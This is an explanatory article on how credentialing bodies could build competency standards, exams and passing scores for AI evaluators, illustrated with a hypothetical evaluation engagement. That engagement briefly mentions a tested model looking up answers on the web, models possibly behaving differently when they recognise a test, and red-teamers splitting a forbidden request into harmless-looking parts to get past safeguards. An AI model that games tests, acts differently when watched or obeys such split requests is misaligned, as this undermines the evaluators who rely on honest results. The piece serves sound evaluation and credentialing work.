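# Competency standards for AI evaluators: whether they can be valid when the work changes within months

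## What AI evaluators do and what a credential is meant to show

An AI evaluator tests an AI system, or examines the safety practices of the company that developed it, and reports the findings. Some evaluators work inside AI companies, while others work for government institutes, non-profits and commercial firms. Regulators, insurers and corporate buyers increasingly rely on the conclusions of these outside evaluators. A competency standard is a written statement of what a person in a given role must know and be able to do, and how well. Physicians, crane operators and financial analysts have such standards, but AI evaluators have no settled one.

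The gap matters more now that outside audits are becoming mandatory. Illinois, for example, has passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Yet buyers have trouble judging the people who offer these audits. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, said in an interview for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2026) that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and that an impressive LinkedIn profile doesn't show whether its owner has ever done the work. Brown sells audits and would probably gain from a scheme that marked out established firms. But the complaint is consistent with the market described by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent assessment of AI, where a Fortune 100 company that needs an evaluator calls one of a handful of recognised names. Older professions dealt with this problem through credentials,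 and credentialing bodies have an established method for writing the standard behind a credential: they study the job, build an examination from the study and set a passing score. The method assumes that the job will stay much the same for years. The systems that AI evaluators test, and many of the techniques they use, can change within months, so it is an open question whether a standard written this way would stay valid long enough to be useful.

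### One engagement, from scoping to report

Official guidance already describes much of the testing side of the job. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guides outside evaluators step by step through automated tests of language models. Nine national governments and the European Union developed it together and issued it in July 2026. A hypothetical engagement shows how those steps fit with the rest of the work.

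Suppose a developer is about to release a new language model. It hires an outside firm to assess whether the model could help criminals break into a hospital's computer network, and whether the developer followed its own published safety policy when it decided on the release. The firm sends a technical tester, who builds and runs tests on models; a domain expert, here a security specialist with years of experience defending hospital networks; and an assurance auditor, who checks an organisation's records against its commitments.

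They begin with a threat model, which describes what could go wrong, how, and through whom. The security specialist supplies most of it. The likely attacker is a small extortion gang of modest skill. Such gangs tend to get stuck when they have to find an exploitable flaw in unfamiliar software, which gives the tester a specific ability to measure. In its guidance, the network tells evaluators to define this "measurement construct" precisely and in advance, because the definition limits what anyone can claim from the results.

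The tester then looks through public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test questions, but none is suitable. Recent models all score near the top on one, so it no longer separates strong models from weak ones. Another has been online for two years, and its answers may have been in the model's training data. So the tester writes 200 new tasks, each containing a passage of medical software with a flaw in it. The model has to find the flaw and explain how an attacker would use it. Evaluators often have to build the test as well as run it. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about a car-industry client worried about distracted driving, a risk that no benchmark covered until her team wrote one.

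Clumsy instructions or wrong settings can make a model fail at a task it is able to do. Evaluators therefore spend much of their time on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. The tester rewrites prompts, raises the amount of reasoning the model may use and, with the developer's agreement, switches off the safeguards that make it refuse. The tester must not tune on the tasks that will produce the reported score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts doing so among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. Following the network's rule of thumb, the tester keeps 4 tasks for exploring by hand, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final run. A second language model grades the explanations against the specialist's criteria, and the specialist grades a sample by hand to check that the automatic grader is reliable.

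In the final run the model appears to solve 36 of the 50 tasks. The tester reads the transcripts and finds that in several cases the model searched the web and found the flaw in a public database, which defeats the purpose of testing it on unfamiliar software. In a rerun without internet access, the model solves 29 of the 50, or 58 per cent. Because there are so few tasks, the uncertainty is wide, with a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 44 to 72 per cent. The tester also searches the transcripts for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, since models may behave differently when they do. The tester finds none, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

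The next step is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. With the safeguards back on, the tester and the specialist spend a week acting as the extortion gang, and they get usable help by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts.

The auditor compares the developer's records with its policy, in which the developer promises to test the final version of every model and get approval from a named committee. The committee's minutes record the approval, but the version number on the developer's own test logs is for a build three weeks older than the one going on sale. A tester with no audit training might never have asked for the minutes or compared the version numbers. The auditor can't tell whether three weeks of changes matter, so she has to ask the tester.

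The team must then reach a conclusion, and there is no universal pass mark. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, suggests that evaluators either name the failures that are unacceptable at any rate or compare the system with something familiar, such as an earlier version or a human. For comparison, the firm had asked junior security staff to try the same 50 tasks, and they solved 12. The specialist points out that finding a flaw is only an early step in an attack. The team therefore writes that the model would make that step easier for a gang of modest skill, and that its safeguards did not reliably prevent this. It also writes that the developer departed from its own policy on testing the final version, and that nobody has tested whether the model could carry an attack through.

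Real engagements seldom divide this cleanly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits of how an AI system's parts fit together and into their surroundings. Nearly two-thirds describe several roles sharing the audit. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", and most of those give no indication of the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. The review covers only one kind of audit, and its literature search ended in November 2024. Practice may have become more settled since then, though Fathom's more recent interviews suggest it hasn't changed much. They portray the expertise as split between a community that knows independence, evidence and how to stand behind a written opinion, and another that knows how AI systems fail and how to catch those failures.

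Anyone writing a competency standard must therefore decide whether it describes one person or three before drafting any exam questions. Existing guidance does not settle this. *Best Practice* explicitly excludes building new evaluations, red-teaming, assessments that need domain experts, and interpreting results, which together made up a large part of the invented team's work. Singapore AISI adds less closely related skills, including handling a client's confidential data and knowing the law that applies to the system under test.

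### Credentials and the bodies behind them

ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people (*Conformity assessment*, 2026), defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". It distinguishes competence from qualification, which means only education, training or work experience that a person can demonstrate. The LinkedIn profiles that Brown complained about list qualifications in this sense.

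Certification is a body's formal statement that a person has met a competency standard. It is voluntary in principle, so people without it may still practise. A licence is a government's permission to do the work. Buckendahl (2017), in *Credentialing*, an introduction to the field for testing specialists, cites a 1977 definition under which a government agency grants a licence after finding that a person has the minimum competence needed to protect public health, safety and welfare. Both kinds of credential concern that minimum. They do not rank the people who hold them and were not designed to help employers pick the best candidate. Buckendahl also warns that the labels mislead, because a certified public accountant and a registered nurse both hold what amounts to a licence. Once a law or an employer requires a voluntary certification, it becomes mandatory, and its sponsor may need more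 evidence to defend it.

A training certificate shows less than a certification does. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Defining Features of Quality Certification and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010) treats training certificate programmes separately from certification because their assessments check whether participants learned what the course set out to teach. Holders usually never have to renew a training certificate, which records what they learned at the time and stays true however much the work changes. Certification means that the holder is competent now. Under ISO/IEC 17024, a certified person is one who has fulfilled the requirements "and continues to fulfil" them. This can stop being true when the work changes, even if the person has done nothing wrong, so certifying bodies require periodic renewal, known as recertification.

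Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation, such as a testing laboratory or a body that certifies people, is competent and impartial. A body that certifies people examines the evaluator and vouches for her, and an accreditor examines that body's procedures and vouches for those. International associations coordinate the accreditors' rules. For example, the global association set a period of 36 months for moving to the new edition of ISO/IEC 17024, and IAS, an accreditor, requires every certifying body it accredits to comply or lose its accreditation (IAS, 2026). Neither the accreditors nor the associations watch an evaluator work, so a buyer who trusts an accredited certification is trusting that someone built and ran the examination properly.

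Two sets of rules dominate this checking. The older comes from the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA). According to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *NCCA Accreditation*, the commission began in 1977, in cooperation with the US federal government, as a body for voluntary certification in health care, and took its present name in 1989 when it opened to all professions. Its 23 standards cover topics including governance, scoring and how exams are run. The last revision started in August 2019 and first applied to applications due in January 2023, according to the institute's *NCCA Standards and Revisions*.

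ISO/IEC 17024 is the international counterpart of the NCCA standards. Its third edition, published in March 2026, replaced one from 2012. Both standards expect a certifying body to keep certification separate from teaching, so that nobody profits from passing their own students. The new edition adds requirements for certifying bodies that use AI in their own processes. Such slow revision does little harm in itself, because both standards regulate how a body certifies people and leave the content of the job to each scheme. ISO/IEC 17024 even cites the accelerating pace of technological change as a reason to develop certification schemes, though it acknowledges that other forms of qualification suit some situations better.

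### Validity as an argument

A credential is useful only if the conclusions people draw from it are sound. Specialists in testing call this validity. Samuel Messick, a psychologist whose 1989 chapter on the subject became a standard reference, held that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they base on it, rather than to the test itself. The same score can therefore support one conclusion but not another. A pass in a statistics exam may be good evidence that a candidate can calculate a confidence interval, but poor evidence that the candidate would notice a model looking up the answers.

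Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence far better than it explained which kind a given case needed. He proposed writing out every step from the candidate's answers to the final decision, then looking for evidence where the argument is weakest. *A Validation Framework for Credentialing Tests* (Kane, Clauser and Kane, 2017) sets out four such steps for credentials. For an examination of AI evaluators, they would be as follows.

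- **Scoring.** The candidate reads a transcript, says that the model cheated, and gets a mark. This is sound if experts agree that the answer is the best one.
- **Generalisation.** The total on one set of questions stands for the candidate's command of the whole body of knowledge and skill, as any other set of questions would have measured it. The support here is mostly statistical.
- **Extrapolation.** Command of the tested knowledge and skill stands for command of what the job requires. This needs evidence that the tested matter is critical, in the sense that a person without it would do the work badly.
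- **Decision.** People above the passing score who meet the other requirements receive the credential, and people below it do not. This needs a defensible passing score.

The interpretation of a score fails if evidence refutes any one of its steps. When the job changes, the step at risk is the extrapolation from scores to job performance. Suppose evaluators stop using a technique that a third of the questions cover. The marking is as fair as before, the scores are as consistent, and every statistic that the certifying body routinely computes may look healthy. The extrapolation still fails, because those questions no longer concern what the job requires.

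The public cares about a fifth step, from competence to protection. Patients, customers and governments who rely on an evaluation should be safer because unfit evaluators did not produce it. Kane, in *The Role of Licensure Tests* (2005), explained why bar examinations do not claim to predict how well a lawyer will perform. There is no good measure of a lawyer's overall performance to check the prediction against, and those who fail never practise, so nobody can observe how they would have done. Kane instead defends the claim that a lawyer who does not know contract law puts clients at risk, even though knowing it does not make anyone a good negotiator. Failing is thus fairly strong evidence that someone is unready, stronger than passing is that someone is ready. Buyers of AI audits could therefore expect a sound credential to screen out some incompetent evaluators, but not to certify that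 any particular audit is good.

Skipping the chain and watching candidates do the job can produce unreliable ratings. Kane reports that the US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to grade medical students at the bedside. When different observers rated the same student with different patients, they agreed no more often than they would have by chance. People's performance varies a great deal from task to task, and it takes a large number of tasks to average out the variation.

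AI evaluators also use the word "validity" for their tests. A test is valid in this sense if it measures the model ability it is supposed to measure and its result holds outside the test. In the invented engagement, the question is whether finding flaws in 50 passages of code is evidence of how useful a model would be to an extortion gang. The validity of a credential concerns the person who ran the test. A novice can get a sound result by running a well-made public benchmark, and even a fully competent evaluator may have no valid test to run. Brown told Fathom that it is very difficult to devise a repeatable test of an AI agent, a system that carries out long chains of actions by itself. According to Brown, an outside auditor often has to test components one at a time and judge from the combined results that the whole is probably safe.

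Much of an evaluator's skill lies in judging whether a test of a model is good enough, so an examination for evaluators ought to include questions about that. The answer key then needs a best answer to each question that experts will defend. Where experts have not yet agreed, the examiners can leave the question out and certify people on the easier part of the job, or keep it and mark candidates against one school of thought.

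## How a competency standard is derived from an analysis of the job

People who write an exam from their own experience tend to test what they know. A lecturer sets questions on theory, and a software vendor sets questions on its own product. Credentialing bodies guard against this with a job analysis, a systematic study of a role's tasks and the knowledge and skills those tasks require. Nurses call it a practice analysis, and some trades call it a job task analysis. The body uses the analysis to draw up an exam blueprint, which lists the exam's topics and each topic's share of the questions.

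An advantage of this method is that the body can justify each exam question. If a failed candidate asks why a question was included, the body can answer that it tests a piece of knowledge, that a certain task needs this knowledge, and that several hundred practitioners said they perform the task and consider it important. Outsiders can inspect the records behind each claim. The body also does not have to measure how well anyone does the job. Kane complains that nobody has a good measure of a lawyer's overall performance, and the same is probably true for AI evaluators. The body can instead show content validity, the degree to which an assessment covers what the job requires, in the right proportions. Content validity is the main support for extrapolating from exam scores to the job.

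Technical testers and assurance auditors each know part of the work of AI evaluation and may underrate the rest. A job analysis would also show where they disagree before anyone sat an exam, because each group would describe its part in writing and the other group would rate it.

### From a panel to a list of tasks

The analysis usually begins with a panel of subject-matter experts, practitioners who supply judgements about the role. *Verification of Occupation/Job/Practice Analysis* (Austin and Parker, 2019) describes one common format, a workshop called DACUM (from "developing a curriculum"). A facilitator helps 10 to 12 experts break the job into broad duties and then into tasks, and the experts also list the related knowledge, tools and trends. Each task has to be specific enough for two readers to picture the same work. A list for AI evaluators might therefore include "reads the transcripts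 of a test run to see whether the model looked up the answers" rather than "evaluates models", which is too vague.

The choice of experts affects every later step. Under the National Commission for Certifying Agencies' *Standards for the Accreditation of Certification Programs* (2021), a certifying body must document how it recruited the panel and prevent any person or group from having undue influence. Most members should hold the certification or practise actively, but newcomers, supervisors, teachers and regulators may join them. The US Department of Defense runs its own certifications, and its *Guidance for NCCA Standard 14* (2015) goes further, recommending that one group of experts write the content, a second verify it and a third validate it. This would be difficult in a field with few experts.

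The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which owns the licensing exam for registered nurses in the United States, uses this procedure on a large scale. For its *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025), staff first interviewed leaders of the profession about coming changes. They then convened a panel of ten nurses, who were new themselves or taught or supervised new nurses. NCSBN asked each member to collect activity logs from at least four new nurses, along with job descriptions and appraisal forms from the workplace. The panel used this material, an earlier list and their own knowledge to write 149 activities, ranging from hand hygiene to the care of women in labour. They checked that each activity was part of a new nurse's work and affected patients' safety.

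### Asking the people who do the work

A survey of practitioners normally follows, because all ten people on a panel can overlook the same thing. Austin and Parker describe the survey as a way to "look over the shoulder" of the panel. They recommend several hundred respondents for a certification exam and say 50 to 100 may be enough when less is at stake.

Respondents rate every task on a few scales, traditionally importance and frequency. Other scales cover how hard a task is to learn, whether a person must already be able to do it when certified, and how much harm follows from doing it badly. Austin and Parker advise against using more than three scales because each adds one rating per task. With 150 tasks, three scales require 450 ratings. They also suggest including a repeated or impossible task to identify people who answer without reading.

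NCSBN kept its survey short by dividing the 149 activities among six versions of the form, with 24 or 25 on each. It emailed 23,747 nurses chosen at random from those who had recently passed the exam. The nurses reported how often they had performed each activity on their last working day, from zero to "5 times or more". They also rated each activity's importance to patients' safety from 1 to 5, and its relevance to clinical judgement from 1 to 4.

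Of the 4,471 nurses who replied, NCSBN excluded 574, mostly because they did not work enough hours as nurses in the United States or had left the screening questions blank. The remaining 3,897 were 16.5 per cent of the nurses its emails had reached. More than 600 people rated each activity, which is plenty for a stable average. But busy or unhappy nurses may have ignored the survey, and they might have answered differently. To check, NCSBN sent a separate survey to nurses who had not responded. Their ratings of importance were close to the original ones, though their ratings of frequency differed for a few activities. This is partly reassuring, but nobody can know how the nurses who ignored both surveys would have answered.

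### From ratings to a blueprint

The body next drops tasks that do not belong in the exam. Under Austin and Parker's rule, each respondent says whether the task is necessary at the time of testing (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the analyst multiplies that answer by the ratings of importance and frequency. If a respondent calls a task necessary, critically important (5) and daily (5), it scores 25. A task rated very important (4) and monthly (3) but not yet necessary scores 0. Other bodies set a minimum average importance, or a minimum share of practitioners who perform the task.

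Such cut-offs can exclude important activities. In an NCSBN survey, only 21.9 per cent of nurses worked in a place that cared for women in late pregnancy or labour. A rule that kept only activities found in at least a quarter of workplaces would have removed childbirth from the nursing exam. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies therefore expects certifying bodies to explain their criteria and document their reasons whenever they depart from the survey data.

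Experts then link the surviving tasks to knowledge and skills, because a written exam mostly tests what a task requires rather than the task itself. For each pair, they judge how necessary the knowledge is to performing the task well. Austin and Parker offer a scale from 0 (not related) to 3 (essential). They call this linking best practice, but also "time consuming and arduous". With 100 tasks and 80 statements of knowledge, there are 8,000 pairs to judge. Linking is useful because it separates knowledge that many tasks share from knowledge that only one needs. Evaluators use their understanding of statistical uncertainty in almost every engagement, whereas the commands of a particular testing program matter only to people who use it. NCSBN surveys nurses' knowledge separately and uses the results to guide question writers, according to its *Report of Findings from the 2024 RN Nursing Knowledge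 Survey* (2025).

The last step turns the ratings into shares of the exam. A common method multiplies importance by frequency and gives each domain, or group of related tasks, a share proportional to the product. Suppose a certifying body has asked AI evaluators to rate four domains for importance, from 1 to 3, and frequency, from 1 to 4. All figures in this example are invented.

| Domain | Importance | Frequency | Product | Share of questions |
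|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running tests | 3 | 4 | 12 | 40% |
| Analysing and reporting results | 3 | 3 | 9 | 30% |
| Examining a developer's records | 2 | 3 | 6 | 20% |
| Responding to danger during a test | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10% |

The products add up to 30, so building and running tests gets 12 ÷ 30, or 40 per cent. The other shares are calculated the same way. An exam of 100 questions would contain 40 on building and running tests and 10 on responding to danger.

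That last domain covers serious but rare events, such as a test that begins to affect real computer systems, when the evaluator must stop the run and alert the right people. The respondents gave it the highest possible importance, but it receives half as many questions as examining records, which they considered less important. If importance alone had set the weights, it would have received 3 ÷ 11, or about 27 per cent, of the questions. If the frequency scale had started at zero, as the nurses' scale did, and no respondent had yet faced such an event, the product would have been zero and the exam would have had no questions on this domain.

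The same happens with real ratings. In NCSBN's survey, dealing with the unsafe practice of other staff averaged 4.59 for importance and 1.98 for frequency, while using approved terminology in patients' records averaged 4.35 and 4.67. Multiplying importance by frequency gives about 9 for dealing with unsafe practice and about 20 for terminology. Respondents rated almost everything as important, so average importance across the 149 activities ranged only from 3.35 to 4.91, while average frequency ranged from 0.59 to 4.88. When importance varies this much less than frequency, a formula that appears to balance the two can end up ranking tasks mainly by how often they occur.

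A body can correct for this by replacing frequency with a rating of the harm that poor performance causes, a scale that Austin and Parker list among those suited to certification. It can also set a minimum share for a domain where mistakes do serious harm. In the invented example, raising the evaluators' fourth domain to 19 per cent and dividing the rest in the old proportions would give 36, 27, 18 and 19 per cent. Neither correction guarantees that certified evaluators can handle an emergency, because a candidate could miss every question on emergencies and still pass if only the total score counts.

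The study led to very little change in the nursing exam. The test plan that NCSBN (2025) proposed for 2026 keeps all the category percentages of the 2023 plan, including 15 to 21 per cent of questions for managing care and 10 to 16 per cent for safety and preventing infection. This may be because the share of time that new nurses reported spending on each of the eight categories of work changed by no more than 0.6 of a percentage point between the 2021 and 2024 surveys. Individual activities came and went, but the broad categories of work stayed stable, which is when the method works best.

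The National Healthcareer Association's *Certified Patient Care Technician/Assistant (CPCT/A) Job Analysis Study* describes an eight-month study in which a task force revised the exam's content outline and sent a survey to more than 29,500 certified technicians. The resulting exam, which the association's board endorsed in April 2025, is based on 93 tasks and 131 statements of knowledge. Patient care makes up 43 per cent of the questions, compliance, safety and professional responsibility 19, infection control 16, collecting blood and other specimens 12, and recording the heart's electrical activity 10. Infection control and heart recordings have nine tasks each but different shares of the questions, so the association evidently did not set the weights by counting tasks alone.

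### Writing questions that match the blueprint

Question writers work from the blueprint and label each question with the part of the outline it tests. An invented example for AI evaluators tests the task of checking transcripts. A model has solved 40 of 60 problems, but the transcripts show that it found ten of those answers on the web. The candidate must choose what to do before reporting how well the model solves unfamiliar problems. One wrong answer is to report 40 of 60. Another is to count the ten as failures and report 30 of 60, although the model might have solved some of them unaided. A third is to discard the ten and report 30 of 50, which could bias the result if the model looked up the harder problems. The best answer is to run the test again without web access. To write the wrong answers, the question writer has to know which mistakes real evaluators make, and a good task list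 helps with that.

Other experts then review each question for accuracy and relevance, and the body tries it out on candidates before counting it towards anyone's score. One way to summarise the experts' views on relevance is a ratio that Charles Lawshe, an industrial psychologist, proposed in 1975. Each expert says whether the knowledge or skill in a question is essential to the job, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If *n* of *N* experts call it essential, the content validity ratio is

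(*n* − *N*/2) ÷ (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if all the experts call it essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. If 8 of 10 experts call it essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) ÷ 5, or 0.6.

Lawshe also published a table of minimum values, meant to rule out agreement by luck. For ten experts the minimum was 0.62, so a question with eight votes narrowly failed. Later researchers found irregularities in the table and recalculated it, with conflicting results. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky used a normal approximation in 2012 and got a minimum of about 0.52 for ten experts, which eight votes would satisfy. Ayre and Scally went back to exact probabilities in 2014. If ten experts each tossed a fair coin, eight or more would land on "essential" in 56 of 1,024 possible outcomes, or 5.5 per cent, just over the customary limit of 5 per cent. Nine or more would do so in 11, or 1.1 per cent. By this calculation,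 a question needs nine votes of ten, a ratio of 0.8, and a panel of five has to be unanimous. The exact calculation is the better guide because the approximation is poor for small panels.

Even a corrected table sets a low bar, since it only requires experts to agree more than they would by chance. The ratio also applies only to the questions that somebody thought to write. Ten experts could agree that every question in an exam for AI evaluators was essential even if the exam left out the auditing half of the job. A body needs the blueprint to find such gaps, and the blueprint can only be as complete as the task list.

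### Professional and legal grounds

Credentialing bodies follow this procedure partly because they may have to defend it. Their main professional reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of researchers and psychologists publish jointly. According to Melconian's *AI and the Future of Testing Standards* (2026), the *Standards* require a credentialing body to define and justify the domain it tests, normally through a job or practice analysis, and to show that its pass and fail decisions are consistent. The *Standards* are not legally binding, but Melconian writes that lawyers and accreditors measure exams against them. He also warns that credentialing bodies' evidence is out of date, though he has a commercial interest in this warning because he runs a firm that sells AI systems to them.

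The current edition dates from 2014. Its publishers appointed a committee to revise it in June 2024, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), and Melconian reported in July 2026 that the revision was still under way. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that specialists who responded to the survey, run by one of the three associations, wanted the new edition to cover AI, automation and technology-based testing. Those requests concern the use of AI in giving and scoring exams and would not change the requirement to study the job, so a body that starts work on a standard for AI evaluators now has little reason to wait for the new edition.

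US employment law gives employers a legal reason to base tests on a job analysis. In 1978 four federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which explained what evidence an employer needed when a test screened out one racial, ethnic or sex group much more than another. As a rule of thumb, the agencies looked for a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 60 per cent of men passed a test and 45 per cent of women did, the women's rate would be three-quarters of the men's, and the employer would have to show that the test was related to the job. One accepted way was to show that the test's content matched important parts of the work, which required a job analysis. The guidelines also applied to licensing and certification to the extent that federal employment law covered them.

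Federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases that rest only on a practice's unequal effects, though an executive order cannot repeal the statute behind the guidelines. Under the guidelines, an employer cannot defend a test of a broad trait, such as judgement or common sense, only by showing that its content matches the job. A certifying body that wanted to examine AI evaluators' judgement would therefore do better to test specific decisions, such as whether to rerun a contaminated test, than to claim to measure judgement in general.

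Accreditation requires certifying bodies to document how they meet these expectations. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies based its rules on the testing *Standards* and the federal guidelines. To earn accreditation, a body must report its job analysis, including the methods, results and participants' characteristics, and publish at least a summary. It must justify any decision to skip the survey. It must also base the exam's weighting on the job analysis and repeat the analysis often enough to reflect current practice. These requirements don't ensure that the ratings are correct, but they give critics something specific to challenge.

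### Whether the ratings deserve trust

Critics point out that a survey of practitioners describes the past. The nurses reported what they had done on their last day at work. NCSBN tries to look ahead by interviewing leaders of the profession, whose predictions the panel considers when it writes the list of activities. But a task that is only expected can get onto the list and then receive almost no weight because nobody performs it yet. A credentialing body could ask respondents how important each task will be in two years. Defenders of the method would reply that a credential is supposed to show that a person can do the job today, and that it is unfair to fail people for not knowing something that may never matter. This reply is persuasive for nursing, but weaker for a job in which much of the work may change while the same exam is still in use.

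People may also exaggerate the importance of their own work. The new nurses rated most activities as more important than the expert panel did. Sincere belief or vanity could explain this, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. A 1997 review by Morgeson and Campion lists 16 social and psychological sources of error in job analysis, including pressure to conform when a committee has to reach a consensus. However, Bhavsar's *The Relationship Between Conscientiousness, Work Attitudes, Job Performance, and Job Analysis Ratings* found that, among 141 employees of a non-profit organisation, ratings of core tasks were unrelated to the employees' attitudes, conscientiousness or performance. Their ratings of voluntary extras, such as helping colleagues, were somewhat related to them. The study covers only one workplace, and everyone there may have inflated the importance of their tasks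 equally.

Inflated ratings do limited damage if everyone inflates them equally. If all respondents doubled every rating, the shares in the blueprint would stay the same, because they depend on ratios. The shares are distorted when groups inflate different tasks and one group is larger. Suppose 300 AI evaluators answer a survey, of whom 240 are technical testers and 60 are auditors. The testers rate the importance of checking a developer's records at 2 out of 5, and the auditors rate it at 5. The plain average is 2.6, but it would be 3.5 if the two groups were weighted equally. Which figure is right depends on whether the credential is for testers, auditors or both, and the survey can't determine that. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies expects certifying bodies to look for such differences between groups and to correct for any imbalance in who responded. They can make that correction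 only if they know the makeup of the profession, and nobody has counted how many AI evaluators belong to each group.

Raters also differ in how they rate the same job. Dierdorff and Wilson's *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (2003) combined 299 estimates of reliability from 46 studies, on a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (perfect consistency). Between raters, the average was 0.77 for specific tasks and 0.61 for general activities such as "supervising the work of others". These averages mix studies with very different numbers of raters, so Dierdorff and Wilson used a standard formula to estimate the reliability of panels of a given size. For a list of 100 tasks, they estimated 0.31 with 5 raters, 0.49 with 15 and 0.57 with 25. Ratings from a handful of experts are therefore a poor substitute for a survey.

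In the same analysis, job holders were the least consistent raters. On a list of 100 tasks, five professional job analysts, who study a job by watching and interviewing the people who do it, had an estimated consistency of 0.76, against 0.39 for five job holders. The figure for analysts rests on only ten estimates, but it suggests that a field with few practitioners might do better to pay trained observers than to send out more questionnaires. Asking about small pieces of work also helps. *Call Me Old Fashioned*, a thesis on the accuracy of job analysis, found that ratings of detailed behaviours came closer to an independent job analysis than overall ratings did. *Effects of descriptor specificity and observability on incumbent work analysis ratings*, with data from 47,137 people in over 300 occupations, found that ratings became less dependable as the thing being rated grew vaguer and harder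 to observe. This makes it harder to build a standard around qualities such as scepticism, which may outlast any particular technique but are difficult to rate consistently.

Raters can agree, however, and still be inaccurate. Sanchez and Levine (2000), in *Accuracy or consequential validity*, argued that we learn little of practical value about a job analysis from how closely raters agree, or from how close their ratings come to some stand-in for the truth. The later book chapter *Evaluating Work Analysis in the 21st Century* explains the reasoning. Ratings can be called accurate only by comparison with an agreed standard of truth, and a job is too loosely defined and too dependent on social convention to have one. On this view, a job analysis is a tool for reaching conclusions about whom to select or what to teach, and people should judge it by how well those conclusions turn out.

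Dierdorff and Wilson accept that consistent ratings can still be wrong, but they regard consistency as a precondition for any valid use of the results. They add that employers are often alarmed to learn that people in the same job describe it differently, and rightly so, because the confusion carries over into everything built on the analysis. Wide disagreement is a sign that raters have different jobs in mind or do not understand the task list. Close agreement rules out that problem but does not show that the ratings are correct.

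NCSBN reads too much into the reliability of 0.92 it reports for its nursing survey when it concludes that the survey "reliably measures the nursing activities necessary for competent RN practice". The figure is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when nurses who rate one activity highly also tend to rate the others highly. It would be high even if some nurses called every activity critically important and the rest called every activity fairly important. The comparison with the expert panel's independent ratings is better evidence. No activity differed by more than 1.14 points in importance, but the panel and the respondents belonged to the same profession and had much the same training.

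To test the accuracy of the ratings properly, a certifying body would need a check from outside the group of raters. *Job Analysis Ratings and Criterion-Related Validity* describes one that compares experts' ratings of how important a skill is with how well measures of that skill predict people's performance at work. AI evaluation lacks the agreed measure of performance this requires. As a cruder check, the body could collect evaluations that later proved wrong, identify which task the evaluators did badly in each, and see whether its experts had rated those tasks as important.

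## How the passing score is set, and how few experts there are to set it

An exam blueprint determines the topics, but the certifying body must also decide how many questions candidates have to answer correctly to pass, a procedure called standard setting. If the pass mark is always 70 per cent, candidates who happen to get an easier version of the exam are more likely to pass. If the body instead passes the best three-quarters of each group, a candidate's result depends on who else sat the exam that day. Bandaranayake (2008), in *Setting and maintaining standards in multiple choice examinations*, rejects both rules for exams that certify doctors, because patients need a safe doctor, and a candidate who is safer than the others may still not be safe enough.

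Credentialing bodies usually set a passing score by imagining a minimally competent practitioner, someone only just good enough to be certified, and working out what that person would score. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, repeat Michael Kane's distinction between the performance standard, the minimally adequate level of performance, and the passing score, which expresses that level as a number on a particular exam. For AI evaluators, the performance standard might describe someone who notices that a model has looked up its answers and knows to rerun the test, but who still needs a senior colleague's help to design a new one. The passing score is the number of questions such a person should get right.

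Ability rises gradually, so there is no gap between competent and incompetent people for experts to discover. Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that even a perfect panel using a perfect method would not find a "true" passing score, because there isn't one. A higher passing score fails more people who deserve to pass, and a lower one passes more who deserve to fail. For airline pilots, Zieky and Perie consider passing the unfit clearly worse. The choice is harder for AI evaluators, because an unfit evaluator could clear a dangerous model, but failing too many fit ones could leave developers without enough people to carry out the audits that Illinois will require.

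The panel of experts normally only recommends a passing score, because the decision depends partly on values. For example, at NBCRNA, which certifies nurse anaesthetists in the US, the governing body can adjust the panel's recommendation before ratifying it, according to NBCRNA's *Standard Setting Process*.

### Judging questions and judging people

The most popular method is named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Babcock writes in *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* that the American Board of Radiology uses it with a panel of volunteers the board has already certified. The panel first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate and practises on a few questions. Each panellist then imagines 100 borderline candidates and estimates how many would answer each question correctly.

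For the earlier question about a model that found ten of its answers on the web, a panellist might think that 70 of 100 borderline evaluators would choose to rerun the test, which gives an estimate of 0.70. With four options, estimates should seldom fall below 0.25, because random guessing is right a quarter of the time. Panellists who gave very high or very low estimates explain their reasons, and everyone may then revise in private. The organisers add up each panellist's estimates to get the score that panellist expects of a borderline candidate. Estimates of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.45 on three questions add up to 2.05, and the total for a 100-question exam might be 66. The panel recommends the average of its members' totals as the passing score.

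A new certifying body can use this method before anyone has sat the exam, but panellists are guessing about imaginary people. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, takes 0.6 as a typical correlation between how difficult experts think questions are and how difficult they turn out to be. He also cites evidence that experts overrate the difficulty of easy questions and underrate that of hard ones. Zieky and Perie therefore recommend a "reality check" against actual candidates' results.

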